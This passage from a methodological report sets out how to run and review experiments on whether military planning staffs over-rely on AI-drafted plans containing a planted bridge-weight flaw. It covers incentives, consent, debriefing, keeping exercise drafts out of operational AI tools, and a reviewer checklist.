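Jo and Raghavan's writing trials suggest that rewards can change how closely people follow an AI, so rewards should be the same for everyone. The West Point cadets received 0.1 percent of their course points for completing the survey, whatever their answers. Officers whose careers may depend on a plan might check more carefully or avoid disagreeing with a superior.

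The quality of earlier drafts may matter more than the quality of the draft under study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A staff that has received twenty sound drafts might therefore check the next one less carefully. To test this, a college could first give staffs short practice problems, some with six sound drafts and others with three sound and three flawed ones, and then give every staff version A.

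An AI model may also change during a study. COA-GPT's designers let researchers swap its components without rebuilding the system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The evacuation study avoids this problem by saving both versions of the draft in advance. If staffs can also question the model, the experimenter should keep one model throughout or record which one each staff used. Testing staffs with versions A and B on the same days ensures that any change affects both groups. Results from the old model still may not apply to its replacement, so the army should repeat a small part of the study with the new one.

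### Consent when the purpose is hidden

Officers can't give fully informed consent to the evacuation study, because telling them about the bridge would ruin the study. The experimenter can tell them that it is about how staffs plan with different materials, that the materials may contain errors, and that they will learn some details only afterwards. Every staff, including the unaided ones, should receive this notice. Officers should also have the right to withdraw their data once they know the full purpose.

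Rank makes it harder for military personnel to refuse to take part in a study. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the US Defense Department's rules for research with its personnel. Researchers need the command's approval. Superiors may not influence subordinates to take part, or be present when researchers recruit them or ask for consent. If a study carries more than minimal risk and recruits people in a group, an independent ombudsperson must attend the recruitment session. With some exceptions, personnel may not be paid for taking part while on duty.

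These rules don't cover evaluations designed only to assess a department programme for the officials who run it. A headquarters that wants to publish its results should not assume this exception applies.

Colleges need additional safeguards because instructors control students' grades. The United States Military Academy's *USMA Regulation 70-25* (2025) has separate sections on deception, class time, extra credit and the coercion of cadets. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, the course director sent the invitation and offered the bonus points, although 293 of the 529 cadets didn't complete it. It would be better if the invitation came from someone who neither commands nor grades the students.

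A staff's recording includes all six officers, so one officer's refusal would make it unusable. The researchers should ask for consent before forming the staffs. Students who refuse can do the same exercise in a staff that the researchers don't study.

### Briefing and debriefing the staffs

The person who briefs the staffs should read from a script and not know where the draft's flaws are. If an officer asks whether anyone has checked the draft, the answer should be the same each time, such as "Use it as you would use any staff product." A casual assurance could affect the results, since the cadets relied more on advisers they believed had been extensively tested.

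Debriefing should wait until the last staff has handed in its order, because officers who know about the flaw planted in the draft will tell others. If the study lasts for months, the experimenter needs a new flaw for each intake.

Without a proper debriefing, officers could learn the wrong lesson. A staff that never noticed the bridge's weight limit may remember the heavy trucks as a good solution, and a staff that did notice may conclude that AI drafts are always wrong about bridges. The experimenter should show both staffs the truck's weight and the bridge's limit, explain that a person planted the error, and have the officers correct their own plans. The officers also need to know that the pier was chosen by coin toss, so that nobody remembers the east pier as the recommended one.

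The experimenter should not give commanders the results of individual staffs or officers. One surviving flaw is weak evidence of a staff's ability, and officers who expect the results to affect their careers will not volunteer again.

### Keeping flawed drafts out of real orders

A flawed draft can do harm if somebody mistakes it for a real plan. V Corps, a US Army headquarters with sites in Kentucky and Poland, intends to put lessons from an exercise into its operational plans immediately, according to DVIDS's *V Corps Validates the Future of European Defense during Warfighter Exercise 26-03* (2026). An officer looking for a useful plan could easily reuse one from an exercise.

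On 9 November 1979, a recorded simulation of a missile attack went beyond North American Aerospace Defense Command headquarters by mistake, causing American air-defence aircraft to take off. Checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. An October 2026 Eurasia Review article recounts the incident and warns that AI could make such leaks harder to notice. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another puts the summary in a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background for an urgent proposal. The exercise label is lost along the way, so an officer sees three reports that agree and doesn't realise they all come from one invented event.

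The same could happen with the overloaded bridge, especially because the error can pass from the draft into the staff's order, slides and recordings. The experimenter should therefore mark every page and file as exercise material, including those for the unaided staffs. The mark must not reveal which drafts contain flaws, but a code number on each copy can identify the version. Someone outside the research team should keep the key in case a copy goes missing. Fictional names for the town, port and units make it harder to mistake the plan for a real one.

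The article also recommends giving exercise tools only the access they need, and only temporarily. For the evacuation study, this means using separate computers that cannot send orders to real units or save files where operational AI tools can search. After the debriefing, the experimenter collects every copy, deletes the drafts from chat histories and search indexes, and keeps the research records in a restricted archive. If a real crisis interrupts the study, the experimenter reveals the flaws and withdraws all the material at once.

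Before the first staff arrives, the team should test these controls with a harmless document, for example by removing its exercise label and trying to send it to an operational system. If the document gets through, the study should not start.

### A checklist for reviewers

Medicine already has guidelines for reporting studies of AI advice. *DECIDE-AI* covers early trials with patients. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, includes the system's intended users and purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two other guidelines. SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to describe the planned system and workflow before a trial, and CONSORT-AI requires them to report how people worked with the system, what skills they needed and what errors occurred.

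A reviewer can ask for the same information about a military drafting tool. To judge whether a study has measured anchoring, the reviewer also needs to ask about the comparison, the flaws and the analysis.

| Question for the reviewer | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Did the experimenter form the staffs first and then assign them at random? | Mistaking better planners for an effect of the draft |
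| Did all the staffs have the same data, time and guidance? | Mistaking extra information or obedience for anchoring |
| Did independent planners find the arbitrary options equally good? | Treating sound judgement as anchoring |
| Did a comparison group show how common each feature and flaw is without the draft? | Counting common ideas and mistakes as copying |
| Did similar staffs find the flaw when they looked for errors? | Mistaking lack of knowledge for anchoring |
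| Did readers code the final orders without knowing the version? | Finding the draft in a plan because they expect it there |
| Did the researchers compare similarity with a suitable baseline, such as a held-out draft? | Mistaking shared doctrine for influence |
| Did an alternative count only if the staff worked on it before choosing? | Counting throwaway COAs |
| Did the analysis treat each staff as one unit? | Claiming 144 observations when there are 24 |
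| Did the researchers choose the main measure and test in advance? | Reporting only the luckiest result |
| Does a claim of no effect come with an interval and a margin? | Declaring a tool safe because the study was small |
| Did the researchers record the model, the officers' experience and the setting? | Applying a result to a different tool or kind of staff |
| Did officers consent freely and learn about the flaws afterwards? | Coercing participants or teaching them something false |
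| Did the researchers account for every flawed draft and every plan based on one? | Letting a planted flaw reach a real order |
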